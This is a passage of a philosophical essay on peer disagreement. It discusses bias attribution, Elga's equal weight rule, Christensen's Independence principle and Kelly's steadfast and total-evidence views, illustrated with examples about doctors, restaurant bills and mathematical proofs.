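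Each step has some support, but the experiments tested the steps separately. In the senator experiment, participants learned of the bias from the profile, so they did not have to infer it from the disagreement. They also said only what they would do. Nobody followed two people through a real dispute to see whether each accusation produced the next.

### Separating bias from inference

A perfect reasoner would also produce many of these results. Demotion, or lowering one's estimate of another person's reliability because that person disagrees, can follow from Bayes' rule, as it did for the two doctors. So people who see more bias in those who disagree with them are not necessarily making a mistake. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross admit that their claim comes close to a tautology, since anyone who knew that a bias was distorting a judgement would presumably change the judgement.

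Changes in people's confidence in their own opinions would be better evidence. In the calculation for the two doctors, the disagreement lowered each doctor's confidence in both their own diagnosis and the colleague. A naive realist could blame the colleague and stay as confident as before. The experiments measured how biased people thought each other, but did not record credences before and after the disagreement. In the study of ten issues, students who read views further from their own also tended to see slightly more bias relative to good reasons behind their own views (a correlation of 0.26), which hints that people do concede something.

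Experimenters could also vary people's initial confidence. Under Bayes' rule, the surer people are of their view, the more they should lower their trust in a dissenter's reasoning. If people blamed dissenters equally whatever their own confidence, or more than their confidence could justify, this would count against the rational explanation.

The results that are hardest to explain by rational demotion involve no disagreement. In the surveys, the average American had not contradicted anyone. A self-favouring prior would produce the gap, and a long history of disputes in which the other side seemed wrong might too. Neither explains why people who had just flattered themselves were more confident that they hadn't, since showing a bias is not evidence of being free of it.

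Researchers can also compare people's predictions with actual behavior. Nicholas Epley and David Dunning asked students to predict how they and others would behave when self-interest was at stake, for example whether they would buy flowers for charity. The students predicted their peers' behavior fairly accurately but overestimated how selflessly they themselves would act. Someone with this bias would be right to suspect a dissenter of self-interest, and wrong only in thinking themselves exempt. But Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner found that people can misjudge others too, overestimating how much a payment would influence other people's willingness to give blood.

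### When both sides want the same thing

Most of these disputes were about subjects like affirmative action, abortion and war, where opponents may differ in values as well as beliefs. A participant who attributed an opponent's view to ideological rigidity may have been describing the opponent's values. The social intelligence test concerned a question of fact, but each student had a personal stake in the answer. None of these experiments gave two people a common goal and a factual question to disagree about.

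Some of these accusations make little sense between people who share the same values. Neither village doctor gains anything from the wrong diagnosis, so neither can easily accuse the other of self-interest, though they might accuse each other of pride instead. They can also still accuse each other of carelessness, stubbornness or poor judgement. The introspection account doesn't depend on values, because a doctor can't feel himself misreading the evidence any more than a voter can. The best evidence that the blind spot matters in purely factual questions is that people with high blind-spot scores paid less attention to other people's guesses about the weight of household objects. In a column for the Association for Psychological Science, Redelmeier and Ross write that only exceptional physicians recognise their own biases, but this is an opinion, not an experimental result.

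It is less clear whether the conflict spiral would occur between people with the same values. Two doctors who want to save the same patients lose something by fighting. But a doctor who thinks a colleague can't be reasoned with may decide that protecting the patients requires discrediting the colleague. Participants were likewise more inclined to discredit the senator with the biased profile. Pronin and colleagues advise opponents to assume that the other side is as honest as they are, and no more honest. They don't expect a neutral third party to settle who is right, because each side would probably think the third party was biased against it.

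People who share values may also not realise it. In *Misperceptions in Intergroup Conflict*, Chambers, Baron and Inman found that partisans on abortion and politics exaggerated their differences with opponents, especially over the values they cared about most. Julia Minson, who worked on the study of ten issues, also told Harvard Magazine that people overestimate how much the other side disagrees with them. A doctor who can't understand how a competent colleague could diagnose bird flu might therefore conclude that the colleague cares less about the patients.

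## The rule against judging by the disputed reasoning

People who blame a disagreement on the other side's bias often start from their own conclusion. For example, they think the disease is malaria, so anyone who says it is bird flu must have made a mistake. Some philosophers object to this first step and favour conciliation, which means moving your credence towards that of the person who disagrees. Others defend steadfastness, which means keeping your credence unchanged. Both camps agree that a dissenter's intelligence, evidence, sobriety and freedom from bias matter. According to Christensen's *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, they disagree about whether you may also use your own reasoning about the disputed question to judge how far to trust the dissenter.

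### The equal weight view

The best-known conciliatory position is the equal weight view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on disagreement breaks it into three claims. The first, Defeat, is that a peer's disagreement gives you a reason to think you are mistaken. The second, Equal Weight, is that this reason is as strong as the one your own opinion gives you for thinking you are right. The third, Independence, is that you may discount the peer's opinion only for reasons that don't depend on the disagreement itself.

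The usual example is a restaurant bill that the philosopher David Christensen introduced in 2007. Suppose you and a friend split a bill of $71.20, add a 20% tip and round each share up to the nearest dollar. You both do the sum in your heads, as you have many times before. When you have disagreed, a calculator has shown each of you right equally often. Neither of you is tired or drunk tonight. You get $43 and your friend gets $45.

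Christensen thinks you should now be about as confident in $45 as in $43, and even most opponents of conciliation accept this. Your answer of $43 is correct, since half the bill is $35.60 and your share of the tip is $7.12. But your friend's sum feels as sound to them as yours does to you. Conciliating means changing your confidence in each answer, not settling on $44, which neither of you believes.

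Defenders of the view also compare people to thermometers. Suppose you and I have equally reliable thermometers, and in the same room yours reads 72 and mine reads 75. It would be silly for you to believe 72 just because that thermometer is yours, or to decide that mine is broken without some sign of a fault besides the disagreement. On this view, people turn evidence into opinions much as thermometers turn heat into readings, so the same rules apply.

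Ordinary testimony supports the same conclusion. If a reliable person tells you something you have never thought about, you have a reason to believe it. It is hard to see why that reason would disappear if you already had an opinion.

### Elga's rule

The philosopher Adam Elga made the view more exact in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006). He proposes that when you learn that someone disagrees with you, your credence that you are right should equal the credence you would have had, before thinking the question through or hearing the other person's answer, that you would be right if such a disagreement arose.

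Suppose you and your friend have kept a record of your last 100 bills.

| | Bills | Only you right | Only your friend right | Both right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 90 | – | – | 88 | 2 |
| Different answers | 10 | 4 | 4 | – | 2 |

You have been right on 92 of the 100 bills, so before you hear your friend's answer, your credence in your own answer should be 0.92. If your friend then gives the same answer, it should rise to 88/90, or about 0.98. If your friend gives a different one, the second row applies, and your credence should fall to 0.4 in your answer and rise to 0.4 in your friend's, leaving 0.2 for the possibility that you are both wrong. On a yes-or-no question, one of you would have to be right, and each answer would get 0.5.

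The same record shows why you needn't worry about people who might have disagreed with you but didn't. You always knew that your friend could get a different answer, and the 0.92 figure already accounts for that. You learn that you are in the second row only when your friend actually disagrees.

Elga's rule also covers people who are not peers. If you had been right in six of the ten disagreements and your friend in two, you would keep a credence of 0.6 in your own answer. The rule takes account of the circumstances of the disagreement too, such as the weather, how much coffee each of you has drunk, and even how absurd each of you finds the other's answer. If you expected beforehand that your friend would be the mistaken one in 80% of your disagreements on hot days, and you then disagree on a hot day, you should be 80% confident that your friend is mistaken.

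The circumstances can't include the calculation itself. If you could count the figure of $71.20 and everything that follows from it among them, you would have to be certain of $43 whatever your friend said. Elga points out that a rule taking account of everything you had learned would amount to conditionalising. The actual rule has content only because it leaves out your reasoning about the disputed question.

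You may have formed your opinion years before you met the person who disagrees with it, so you may never have assessed that person without already holding the opinion. Elga therefore asks what you would think of the other person if you set aside your reasoning on this one question, just as you might set aside everything you had read in the tabloids when judging a celebrity. Elga compares this to Hanson's pre-prior, and it has a similar problem, because it isn't always clear what opinion of the person you would have left. Elga accepts that there may be no answer when a dispute is closely connected to many others.

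Elga's rule differs from averaging, the simplified version many writers use, in which credences of 0.7 and 0.3 both become 0.5. Under Elga's rule, two people who each have a credence of 0.92 in the same answer should both move up to 0.98 on the record above, whereas averaging would leave them at 0.92. Christensen similarly argues that if your credence is 0.92 and a friend's is 0.91, you should become more confident, because your friend has checked your thinking and nearly agrees.

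### The argument from counting disagreements

Elga argues that giving your own opinion any extra weight leads to an absurd result. Suppose you and a friend watch a series of races between two horses, and you start out thinking you are equally good at seeing which horse won. Nobody tells you the official results. Whenever the two of you disagree, you are 70% confident that you are right. After ten disagreements, you would be about 85% sure that you had been right more often than your friend. After 100, you would be more than 99.99% sure. You would then think you were a much better judge than your friend, although you had only compared your friend's answers with your own.

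Even if you have judged the races better than your friend, comparing your answers gives you no evidence of it. Elga likens this to testing your colour vision by looking at a red wall, noting that it looks red, and counting that as a success. The test would be worthless even if your colour vision were perfect. The same argument rules out giving your own opinion less weight than a peer's.

The philosopher David Enoch accepts the consequence that Elga finds absurd. Justin (2025) explains in *More Hope for Conciliationism* that Enoch thinks you can't treat your own mind as one instrument among others. When you believe that the disease is malaria and a colleague believes it is bird flu, you see the situation as one where it is malaria and your colleague believes otherwise, rather than as two conflicting beliefs. Enoch still thinks you should lower your confidence in malaria and your trust in both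 of you, but your trust in the colleague should fall further. He thinks that refusing to rely on your own abilities beyond what your track record supports would lead to scepticism about everything.

Justin replies that Enoch counts the disagreement twice, once as evidence of your mistake and once as evidence of your colleague's. This seems hasty, since a single use of Bayes' rule lowered the first village doctor's confidence in both the diagnosis and the colleague. Elga's argument is a better reply to Enoch. The first doctor began by rating their own diagnosis above the colleague's. Under Elga's rule, the doctor wasn't entitled to that difference if it came from the patient's symptoms, which both doctors had seen. Had the doctor rated the two diagnoses equally, as the rule would require of peers, their trust in themselves should have fallen as far as their trust in the colleague.

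Disagreements can still teach you something if you start with an advantage. Christensen imagines that everyone owns a different almanac. You have good reason to think yours is 98% accurate, because you bought it from a reliable publisher. You think that 99% of the others are just as good, but that 1% come from a careless publisher and are right only 1% of the time.

Suppose that mistakes in different almanacs are independent, and that a stranger's almanac contradicts yours on a true-or-false question. Your credence that yours is right should fall from 0.98 to about 0.60. If the stranger's almanac contradicts yours on a second, unrelated question, your credence that yours is right on the first should rise to about 0.93, and after a third contradiction it should be above 0.99. Two good almanacs would hardly ever disagree three times in a row, so one of them is almost certainly bad, and you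 were already sure that yours was good.

Christensen thinks you can reason in the same way about a stranger at a meteorology seminar who rejects everything you say. You need only notice how often the two of you disagree and be surer of your own basic competence than of the stranger's, without assuming that any of your disputed opinions are true. But the stranger can reason this way too. If each of you starts out surer of yourself, each will end up convinced that the other is incompetent, as the two unlucky doctors did, without either breaking Independence. So Independence can't stop people from demoting each other if they began with different evidence about their own competence or with priors that favour themselves.

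### What Independence forbids

Christensen writes that I should evaluate another person's opinion "in a way that doesn't rely on the reasoning behind my initial belief". The principle is meant to block arguments like this: "My friend says $45. But the answer is $43, so my friend is wrong, and I needn't worry about the disagreement." My friend's answer is evidence that I may have made a mistake in working out $43. If I argue this way, I dismiss that evidence by assuming that I made no mistake.

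A beginner could use the same argument to dismiss any number of experts. Your friend could also use it against you, with the two answers swapped. If it entitled you to judge your friend less reliable, it would seem to entitle your friend to do the same to you, and you could both go on doing this for as long as you disagreed. Independence bars both of you from using the argument. Some steadfast philosophers reply that it should bar only the person whose sum was wrong.

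Setting aside only the conclusion isn't enough, because you could still say "Our shares before rounding are $42.72, so $45 can't be right", which begs the question just as badly. But it is hard to say how much more to set aside. Almost everything you believe may lend some support to your conclusion, and if you set all of it aside you would have no opinion of your friend left. Christensen suggests setting aside only what is in dispute. If your friend agrees that the shares come to $42.72 and still insists on $45, you may use the agreed figure when you judge what has gone wrong.

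You may also use facts about your reasoning, as long as you don't rely on the reasoning itself. For example, you may consider that you did the sum in your head, that you felt alert, or that you had drunk two glasses of wine. You could have judged how much these things matter before you saw the bill. Christensen uses this distinction to explain why you may dismiss a friend whose answer seems crazy without breaking Independence.

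Christensen argues that in arithmetic you can't weigh your reasons for $43 against your friend's disagreement without setting your reasoning aside to some extent. Given the bill, $43 follows with certainty, and nobody's fallibility makes it less certain. If you gave the sum its full weight, you should stay certain of $43 however many people disagreed and however much wine you had drunk, which hardly anyone accepts. So even philosophers who think disagreement should count for only a little must accept that you should partly set the sum aside.

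Independence covers how to assess the other person, but not how to respond to that assessment. On a strict rule, you would have to give way unless you had independent reason to think yourself the better judge. Christensen rejects this because if someone disputed nearly everything you believe, you would have no independent reasons left and would have to give way on everything. He prefers a milder rule, on which you give way to the extent that you have strong independent reason to think the other person is as good a judge as you are.

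### Cases where the disputed reasoning seems usable

Lord (2013), in *From Independence to Conciliationism*, argues that Independence is false. Suppose you have moved into a flat where someone called Adams used to live. Letters for Adams keep arriving, and Priscilla, who sorts the mail, believes that Adams still lives there. You know that only you and your roommate live there. Lord thinks you may dismiss Priscilla's opinion for that reason, but Independence forbids this because it is also your reason for thinking that Adams has gone.

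A defender of Independence can say that you may dismiss Priscilla because you have more evidence than she does. You can state that fact without relying on the evidence itself. Lord thinks this reply makes things worse, because you could say that you had more evidence but not what it was.

The referee seems less absurd once we separate persuading Priscilla from deciding how far her opinion should change yours. You will naturally try to persuade her by telling her about the lease and the rooms, and Independence doesn't forbid that. To decide how far to change your own opinion, you need only know that she is going by the letters, which you have already taken into account.

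Lord also considers narrower versions of the principle. One applies only to people who share your evidence. But a philosophy teacher and a student may read the same passage and disagree about what it concludes, and Lord thinks the teacher may dismiss the student's reading by pointing to the decisive sentence. Another version applies only to peers, which avoids this case. But it doesn't explain what is wrong with a student who says "I think it concludes the opposite, so my teacher must be mistaken", and Christensen defended Independence partly because it explains why such reasoning is wrong.

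Lord thinks that even the version of the rule for peers is false, because you could dismiss a roommate who had all your evidence and still insisted that Adams lived with you. Steadfast philosophers often rely on extreme disagreements like this one. Lord allows that conciliation might be right for other reasons.

Andrew Moon gives counterexamples of a different kind. Christensen's *Formulating Independence* presents a version in which a reliable source called Cho tells Boris that Peggy is at a party, and also that if Peggy is there, Quinn is unreliable about where Peggy is. Quinn then tells Boris that Peggy isn't at the party. Boris puts Cho's two statements together and dismisses what Quinn says. This seems sensible, yet Boris has used the disputed claim that Peggy is at the party to show that Quinn is unreliable.

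Moon would add exceptions to the principle to allow for such cases. Christensen worries that these exceptions would let question-begging back in. Suppose two forecasters have the same data and one says, "Our data make rain very probable, so my colleague must have misread them." The forecaster hasn't assumed that it will rain, so one of Moon's exceptions might allow the argument, but the argument still begs the question.

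Arsenault and Irving used trick questions to argue against Independence. If you nearly fell for a trick yourself, you have some reason to think that a friend of similar ability did fall for it, but you know about the trick only from the reasoning in dispute. Brauer objected that doing a sum again seems worth something, even though it is the same sum. The distinction between reasoning and facts about it helps with repetition, because you may use the fact that you got $43 three times running. It helps less with trick questions, because although it is a fact about your reasoning that you nearly gave a different answer, you have to trust the answer your friend disputes to see that the other one was a mistake.

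### Christensen's reformulation

*Formulating Independence* rewrites the principle in terms of a hypothetical credence, the one that would be rational if you ignored everything your evidence directly implies about the disputed claim. You would still take into account the fact that you reached a certain credence on the basis of that evidence, and whatever you know about how reliable you are. On this version, your final credence should reflect the hypothetical one.

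In Christensen's main example, Alicia learns two facts about some people's birthdays from a reliable source, correctly deduces a third, and becomes 99% confident of it. She then finds out that someone had slipped her a drug that impairs this kind of reasoning. In the past, 30% of the answers she was confident of while on the drug were wrong. Her deduction is valid, but she can't use it to show that the drug didn't affect her this time. She should set the deduction aside, ask how likely a drugged person is to be right when confident of such an answer, and lower her credence to about 0.7. Elga's rule for disagreement also covers this case.

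The new version also gives the right result for Boris. He formed an opinion on the word of a source he knew to be reliable. The source had cast doubt in advance on a person he knew nothing about, and that person then denied the opinion. People in that position are usually right, and Boris can see this without assuming anything about where Peggy is.

Christensen asks you to ignore only what the evidence directly implies, because the same evidence can also bear on how reliable your friend is. Suppose your friend tends to make mistakes when a bill contains sevens, and tonight's bill contains three of them. You used the figures on the bill to work out your share, so if you had to ignore all the evidence you used, you couldn't take the sevens into account. But they are a reason to worry less about your friend's disagreement.

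In a similar medical example, a doctor called Freny reads a blood test that rules out one disease by simple reasoning and another only by complicated statistics. She then learns that she has taken a drug that impairs statistical reasoning but not simple reasoning. She should remain confident that the patient doesn't have the first disease and become less confident about the second, although both conclusions came from the same test. The new version allows this because it depends on how she reached each conclusion.

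Christensen offers these formulations as sketches. They fit people who form an opinion first and then learn that they may have made a mistake. But as Christensen points out, most people come to a controversial question already knowing that others disagree about it, so they never had an opinion based on the direct evidence alone.

Justin suggests a different repair, on which you set aside only the reasoning that the new evidence calls into question. Boris may then use what Cho said about Quinn, because Quinn's denial casts doubt on Peggy's whereabouts, not on Quinn's reliability. But suppose Cho had told Boris that Peggy was at the party and that there were no drugs there, and someone then warned Boris that his drink contained a drug that ruined his ability to draw conclusions from such statements. Boris couldn't dismiss the warning by concluding from Cho's statements that the party was drug-free,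 because the warning calls that inference into question. Justin admits that it is often unclear which reasoning a disagreement calls into question, which is the difficulty Christensen met in deciding how far back to go.

### Whether conciliation undermines itself

Philosophers disagree about conciliation, so conciliationists seem bound to lose confidence in their own view. This needn't be a disaster, because many truths are hard to believe rationally at times when the evidence happens to point the other way. But Christensen's *Epistemic Modesty Defended* (2013) describes two worse problems.

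The first is instability. Connie becomes 99% confident of conciliation, then talks to Steadman, a philosopher she regards as her equal, who is just as confident of steadfastness. Connie conciliates and lowers her credence to 0.5. But now she thinks it only 50% likely that she should have conciliated. If she shouldn't have, her credence should still be 0.99. She splits the difference between the two recommendations and moves up to about 0.75. Conciliation now looks likelier to be right, so she should conciliate more, which takes her down to about 0.62, and so on. Matt Weiner, replying to Brian Weatherson, showed that such adjustments can settle down. If c is Connie's credence in conciliation, they stop when

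c = c × 0.5 + (1 − c) × 0.99

which gives a c of about 0.66. Even so, Christensen finds the result odd. The likelier Connie thinks conciliation is, the more weight she gives to the advice to doubt it.

Elga raised the second problem in 2010. Suppose your own assessment of the arguments gives you a credence of 0.9 in some philosophical theory, and conciliation requires you to lower it to 0.52 because many good philosophers reject the theory. Many good philosophers also reject conciliation, so conciliation requires you to doubt conciliation itself. If you do, you should give less weight to the philosophers who reject the theory, and raise your credence in it above 0.52. Conciliation therefore requires both a credence of exactly 0.52 and a higher one, and a rule that requires incompatible credences in the same situation can't be right. Elga concluded that "There is no good reply".

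Elga's solution is to conciliate about everything except how to respond to disagreement. The same argument applies to any basic rule for forming beliefs that ever tells you to doubt it, so the exception is not special pleading. Elga concludes that every consistent basic rule must be dogmatic about its own correctness.

Christensen replies that the exemption is hard to accept given how you came to believe the rule. You worked through difficult arguments, as you would for any other philosophical view, and you know you often get such things wrong. To be certain of the rule while philosophers you regard as better than you reject it, you would have to think either that you are unusually reliable on this one subject or that you got lucky this time. You have no independent reason to think either. Someone who was right about the restaurant bill could also claim to have been lucky, and conciliationists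 don't accept that as a reason to stay confident.

Christensen also argues that the inconsistency argument proves too much. Suppose you think about a hard question for ten minutes, then learn that many people, most of them cleverer than you, have studied it for a long time and all independently reached the opposite answer. Surely you should become less confident. But any principle that requires this could itself be what they all reject, and then Elga's argument would apply to it. The argument would also apply to steadfast views that give dissent a little weight, and to the principle that you should doubt an opinion if you learn that someone drugged and brainwashed you into holding it.

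The argument also assumes that doubts about a rule should affect how far you follow it. Without that assumption, you could consistently follow conciliation by lowering your credence in the theory to 0.52, then come to doubt conciliation and still keep the 0.52. This would be strange, since your credence would rest on a rule you no longer trusted. Conciliationists can't easily reject the assumption, because the restaurant bill case depends on a similar one, that doubts about your arithmetic should affect your confidence in its result.

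Bryan Frances tried to avoid the problem by following the conciliatory rule without believing it, because he thought it was at least close to the truth. Christensen answers that steadfast philosophers also deny that it is close to the truth.

Christensen's own solution is that rationality includes more than one ideal, and that the ideals sometimes conflict. One ideal is to take seriously any evidence that you have made a mistake. Another is to keep your opinions in line with what you think your evidence supports. Together they lead to conciliation in ordinary cases, but when you get evidence against conciliation itself, you can't satisfy both, although some responses may still be better than others. Christensen thinks accepting this conflict is better than ignoring evidence of your own mistakes. A doctor who makes a confident diagnosis, then discovers that she has hardly slept and that many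 rested colleagues disagree, would be irrational to remain as confident.

Christensen's solution conflicts with the standard account, in which a rational person's credence in any logical truth is 1. On his view, someone who has proved a theorem and then hears from an expert that the proof is wrong may be most rational with a credence below 1, even if the proof is right. There may then be no simple formula for rational belief. But Alicia's case raises the same problem without any disagreement about conciliation, since she has a good reason to doubt a valid deduction. If her case is convincing, conciliationists can adopt Christensen's solution without accepting much that they didn't already accept.

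Jonathan Dixon renewed the objection in a simpler form in 2024. If peers who disagree should suspend belief, and peers disagree about conciliation, then they should suspend belief in conciliation. Dixon adds that any defence of conciliation will almost certainly rest on premises that some peers reject, and so will undermine itself too.

Justin answers by replacing all-or-nothing belief with credences. If you should adopt a weighted average of your peers' credences, disagreement needn't leave you undecided. For example, if nine equally weighted peers have a credence of 0.8 in conciliation and one has a credence of 0.1, the average is 0.73. A conciliationist could therefore remain fairly confident despite some dissent, but only if most of the relevant philosophers favour the view, and Justin himself describes its reception as largely negative in his survey of the debate. With five peers at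 0.8 and five at 0.1, the average would be 0.45. David Jehle and Branden Fitelson also showed that if two people are peers on some claims but not on others, averaging only their credences in the former can leave them with credences that don't add up to 1. Justin doesn't claim that averaging is the right rule, only that some version of conciliation might survive Dixon's argument.

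## Arguments for standing firm

Even if conciliation can't be defended on its own terms, that doesn't mean you may ignore a peer who disagrees with you. Steadfast philosophers have offered several arguments that you sometimes may, and it matters who can use each one. If the first village doctor can use an argument to stay sure of malaria, the second may be able to use it to stay sure of bird flu, and each may then accuse the other of reasoning badly. Both accusations are true only if both doctors reasoned badly, and an argument showing that both reasoned well would make both accusations false.

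Most of these arguments concern people who have the same evidence, so suppose the two doctors have now studied the same test results.

### Right reasons

Kelly (2005), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, denied that two peers who disagree are in the same position. Suppose the results do point to malaria. The doctors are equally able and well informed, but only the first has read the results correctly. How well someone has weighed the evidence affects how far we should trust their conclusion, so Kelly thinks the first doctor may take this difference into account. The first doctor can still regard the colleague as equally able in general, just as a chess player can beat someone of equal skill.

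The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument roughly like this:

1. Before the doctors talk, what they ought to believe depends on the test results.
2. Talking gives them two more pieces of evidence, that one competent doctor concluded malaria and that another concluded bird flu.
3. These are equally strong and point in opposite directions, so they cancel out.
4. What the doctors ought to believe therefore still depends only on the test results.

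If the results support a credence of 0.9 in malaria, the first doctor should stay at 0.9 and the second should move there.

Jonathan Matheson objected that the first doctor knew their own opinion before the conversation began. If that opinion was already part of the evidence for malaria, the colleague's opinion cancels it and leaves the first doctor with less support than before. Kelly had a possible answer, though he did not think it decisive. A doctor listing the evidence for malaria includes blood tests and symptoms, but not "I believe it is malaria". The opinion may be only a stand-in for the evidence behind it. Similarly, an insurer charges teenagers more because they tend to drive recklessly, but if it knew exactly how one teenager drove, it would learn nothing more from the driver's age.

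The comparison works only if the doctor can read the tests as reliably as the insurer can read a complete driving record. A juror who has seen the same fingerprints as a forensic expert still learns something from the expert's verdict, because the juror may have misread them, just as the doctor may have misread the tests.

Kelly also argued that it can't matter whether anyone actually disagrees. Philosophers have long been divided over Newcomb's Problem, a puzzle about whether to take one box or two. If a tyrant killed everyone on one side, the survivors would all agree, but their arguments would be no better. Kelly concluded that only the quality of the reasons for dissent should worry us. But the survivors' agreement is worthless as evidence because we know how it came about. If people who were free to disagree had all reached the same answer, a student who found the arguments evenly balanced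 would have some reason to look at them again.

Titelbaum (2015), in *Rationality's Fixed Point*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. A false belief is often rational, because evidence can mislead, but Titelbaum claims that "Mistakes about the requirements of rationality are mistakes of rationality." He limits the claim to matters that people can know without relying on experience. So you could still rationally be wrong about whether someone has written a true principle of rationality on a napkin, because you might have misread it.

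Titelbaum argues that the peer who read the evidence correctly should not give way. The argument starts from the premise that akrasia, which is holding an attitude while believing it irrational to hold it, is itself irrational. Suppose rationality requires a credence of 0.9 in malaria, but the colleague persuades the first doctor that rationality forbids that credence. Keeping it would then be akratic, and changing it would break the requirement. The doctor would be irrational either way, so a fully rational doctor could not have been persuaded.

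Conciliationists have some replies to this argument. It rules out false beliefs about what rationality requires, but a doctor who conciliates may only become unsure what the tests support. The doctor may also think that rationality requires one credence given the tests alone and a lower one given the tests and the colleague's opinion.

Field (2019), in *It's OK to Make Mistakes*, also rejects Titelbaum's thesis. The natural view is that a rational belief can be mistaken on any subject. Field admits that this view is puzzling when the subject is rationality itself, because combined with the ban on akrasia it seems to produce inconsistent requirements. But Titelbaum's thesis has a problem too. If evidence about your own reasoning can never make a correct response irrational, then Alicia can rationally stay 99% confident of her deduction even after learning that she was drugged.

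Littlejohn argues in *Disagreement and Defeat* that the right-reasons view also has trouble with evidence against itself. Some graduate students might have evidence that mostly favours conciliation. If they ought to believe what their evidence supports, the right-reasons view requires them to reject that very view. Titelbaum can reply that no evidence, taken as a whole, supports a false theory of rationality, but anyone who rejects his thesis will also reject this reply.

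On the right-reasons view, at most one of the doctors may stand firm. If the tests point to malaria, the first doctor is right to say that the colleague misread them, and the colleague is wrong to say the same of the first. But both doctors will think they read the tests correctly, and they cannot use the view to find out which of them did.

### Why Kelly changed his mind

Kelly ends his 2005 paper by imagining that he might one day give in to the many people who disagreed with it, which he thought would be craven. He did later change his view, but because of an argument, not the number of people who disagreed. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly (2010) imagines a mathematician who finds a correct proof of a famous conjecture and is practically certain of it. One after another, four careful colleagues independently declare the proof unsound, and eventually the whole profession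 rejects it.

It would be unreasonable for the mathematician to stay practically certain. But if the first colleague's verdict counted for nothing, the mathematician could remain just as certain, dismiss the second colleague's verdict too, and so on through the whole profession. So the first verdict must count for something. Giving a peer's view no weight means being certain that the peer made the mistake, and Kelly thinks you can't reasonably be certain of that even when it is true.

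He also came to think that opposing opinions still affect what one should believe, because adding one of each leaves a larger share of the total evidence favouring neither side. If the test results alone supported 0.9, the doctors should end up somewhere between 0.5 and 0.9.

### The evidence behind the opinions

Kelly still rejects the equal weight view because it lets your peers' opinions alone settle what you ought to believe. He argues for the total evidence view, on which what you ought to believe depends on all your evidence, including both your peers' opinions and the material those opinions are about.

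Suppose the test results support a credence of 0.3 in malaria, but both doctors misread them, and one arrives at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. They meet and average their credences to 0.8. Neither credence was reasonable before they met, and Kelly doesn't see how averaging them could make 0.8 reasonable. Under Elga's rule, the doctors might end up above 0.8, since the rule allows agreement between peers to raise their confidence.

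Kelly thinks the equal weight view has an even worse consequence for someone working alone. If the average of the peers' opinions determines what four people ought to believe, or three, or two, it should also determine what one person ought to believe. The average of one opinion is that opinion, so whatever that person concluded would be rational. Elga's rule avoids this because it bases a person's credence on their track record, not on how confident they feel.

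But Roger White objected that on such a rule the strength of the evidence makes no difference. Robert Pasnau works through the objection in *Veiled Disagreement* (2014). Suppose the tests make malaria 95% likely, and a colleague who is right 70% of the time says it is bird flu. If the colleague's errors don't depend on these particular tests, Bayes' rule puts the probability of malaria at

(0.95 × 0.3) / (0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7) ≈ 0.89

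After the colleague disagrees, the probability of malaria is 0.5 only if the colleague's reliability equals the probability of malaria given the tests alone. So a defender of equal weight has to hold that the probability given the evidence always equals the two peers' reliability, which seems false when the evidence is unusually strong.

Pasnau accepts that the two must match, but says we should measure reliability more finely. Someone who gets 90% of an arithmetic test right might get 98% of the word problems right and only 60% of the graph questions. Similarly, doctors who are right 70% of the time overall may be right 95% of the time when test results are as clear as these. If so, the colleague's dissent does bring the probability down to 0.5. The doctors can't narrow the measure to this one diagnosis, since each thinks the other is wrong. Pasnau suggests that they consider every detail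 of the dispute except which side they are on.

This explains how strong evidence can make a peer more confident before a disagreement. But once equally reliable peers disagree, they still end up with a credence of 0.5 however strong the evidence is, and Kelly objects to this.

Matheson accepts that 0.8 is rational for the doctors who settle on it, and compares them to a logician who has made a subtle error in a proof. If a capable colleague checks the proof and approves it, it seems reasonable for the logician to be confident, even though the proof is invalid. The doctors also have strong evidence that happens to mislead them. Kelly agrees that this can happen when many people independently make the same mistake, but not when only two do.

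The other reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Christensen, is that the doctors respond rationally to each other but still end up with an irrational credence, like Jack's belief in an intruder downstairs. This seems right, but it limits the equal weight view to how the doctors should respond to each other, so splitting the difference no longer settles what they ought to believe.

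The total evidence view has no formula for how far to move when someone disagrees. In one of Kelly's examples, two people add ten three-digit numbers in their heads as someone reads them out, and get 5,863 and 5,883. Neither remembers the numbers, so the two answers are all the evidence they have, and they should split the difference. If they went through the written list together and still disagreed, the one with the correct sum could be fairly confident in it. An opinion counts for more when more people reach it independently, so hundreds of Oxford philosophers who took a view from the same teachers add little support beyond the teachers' own.

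As on the right-reasons view, at most one side may stay close to its original opinion when the evidence supports only one answer. Kelly adds that someone who has read the evidence correctly usually has more reason to think so than someone who has misread it. This breaks the tie between peers and can even allow one to stop regarding the other as a peer. Suppose a fellow student seems sensible in the first week of a seminar, but then seems to answer every objection badly. You may stop regarding them as a peer if the answers really are bad, but not if your own dogmatism keeps you from seeing the answers' merits. Kelly admits that the two situations might feel the same.

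### Having evidence and being able to show it

A student you had demoted might ask what evidence you had against them. You could only point to the questions on which you disagreed, and the student would deny having got those wrong. Citing their answers as proof would be pointless, but Kelly argues that the answers may still be good evidence. The philosopher Timothy Williamson coined the term "dialectical conception of evidence" for the idea that something counts as evidence only if you could properly cite it to an opponent. On that idea, a sceptic who accepted nothing as evidence would leave everyone else with none.

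Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, accepts that you may think your way of weighing evidence is more rational than someone else's even if you can't defend it without begging the question. Hume showed that we have no such defense even for our habit of expecting the future to resemble the past.

A doctor may be right to believe that a colleague has misread the tests, even if she can't show it. Conciliationists can accept this and still think that a peer's dissent gives her a reason to doubt her own reading, whether or not she can convince the peer. A doctor who says "I can't prove it to you, but I'm right" may also be the one who has misread the tests.

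### Absurd disagreements

Some disagreements seem too extreme to take seriously. If you work out your share of a restaurant bill as $43 and a friend says $450, more than the whole bill, hardly anyone would think you should give the two answers equal weight. Lackey (2008), in *A justificationist view of disagreement's epistemic significance*, tries to explain the difference between such cases and ordinary disagreements.

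In Lackey's example, she and Harry, a colleague of six years, are working out how many people from their department will attend a conference. Two are going on Wednesday and two on Thursday, so she says four will attend. Harry replies that 2 + 2 does not equal 4. Lackey argues that she had overwhelming reason to believe that 2 + 2 = 4 before Harry spoke, and that when someone denies a claim so obvious, something must be badly wrong with one of the two people. She knows much more about her own alertness and sincerity than about Harry's, so the best explanation is that something is wrong with him, and she needn't become less confident.

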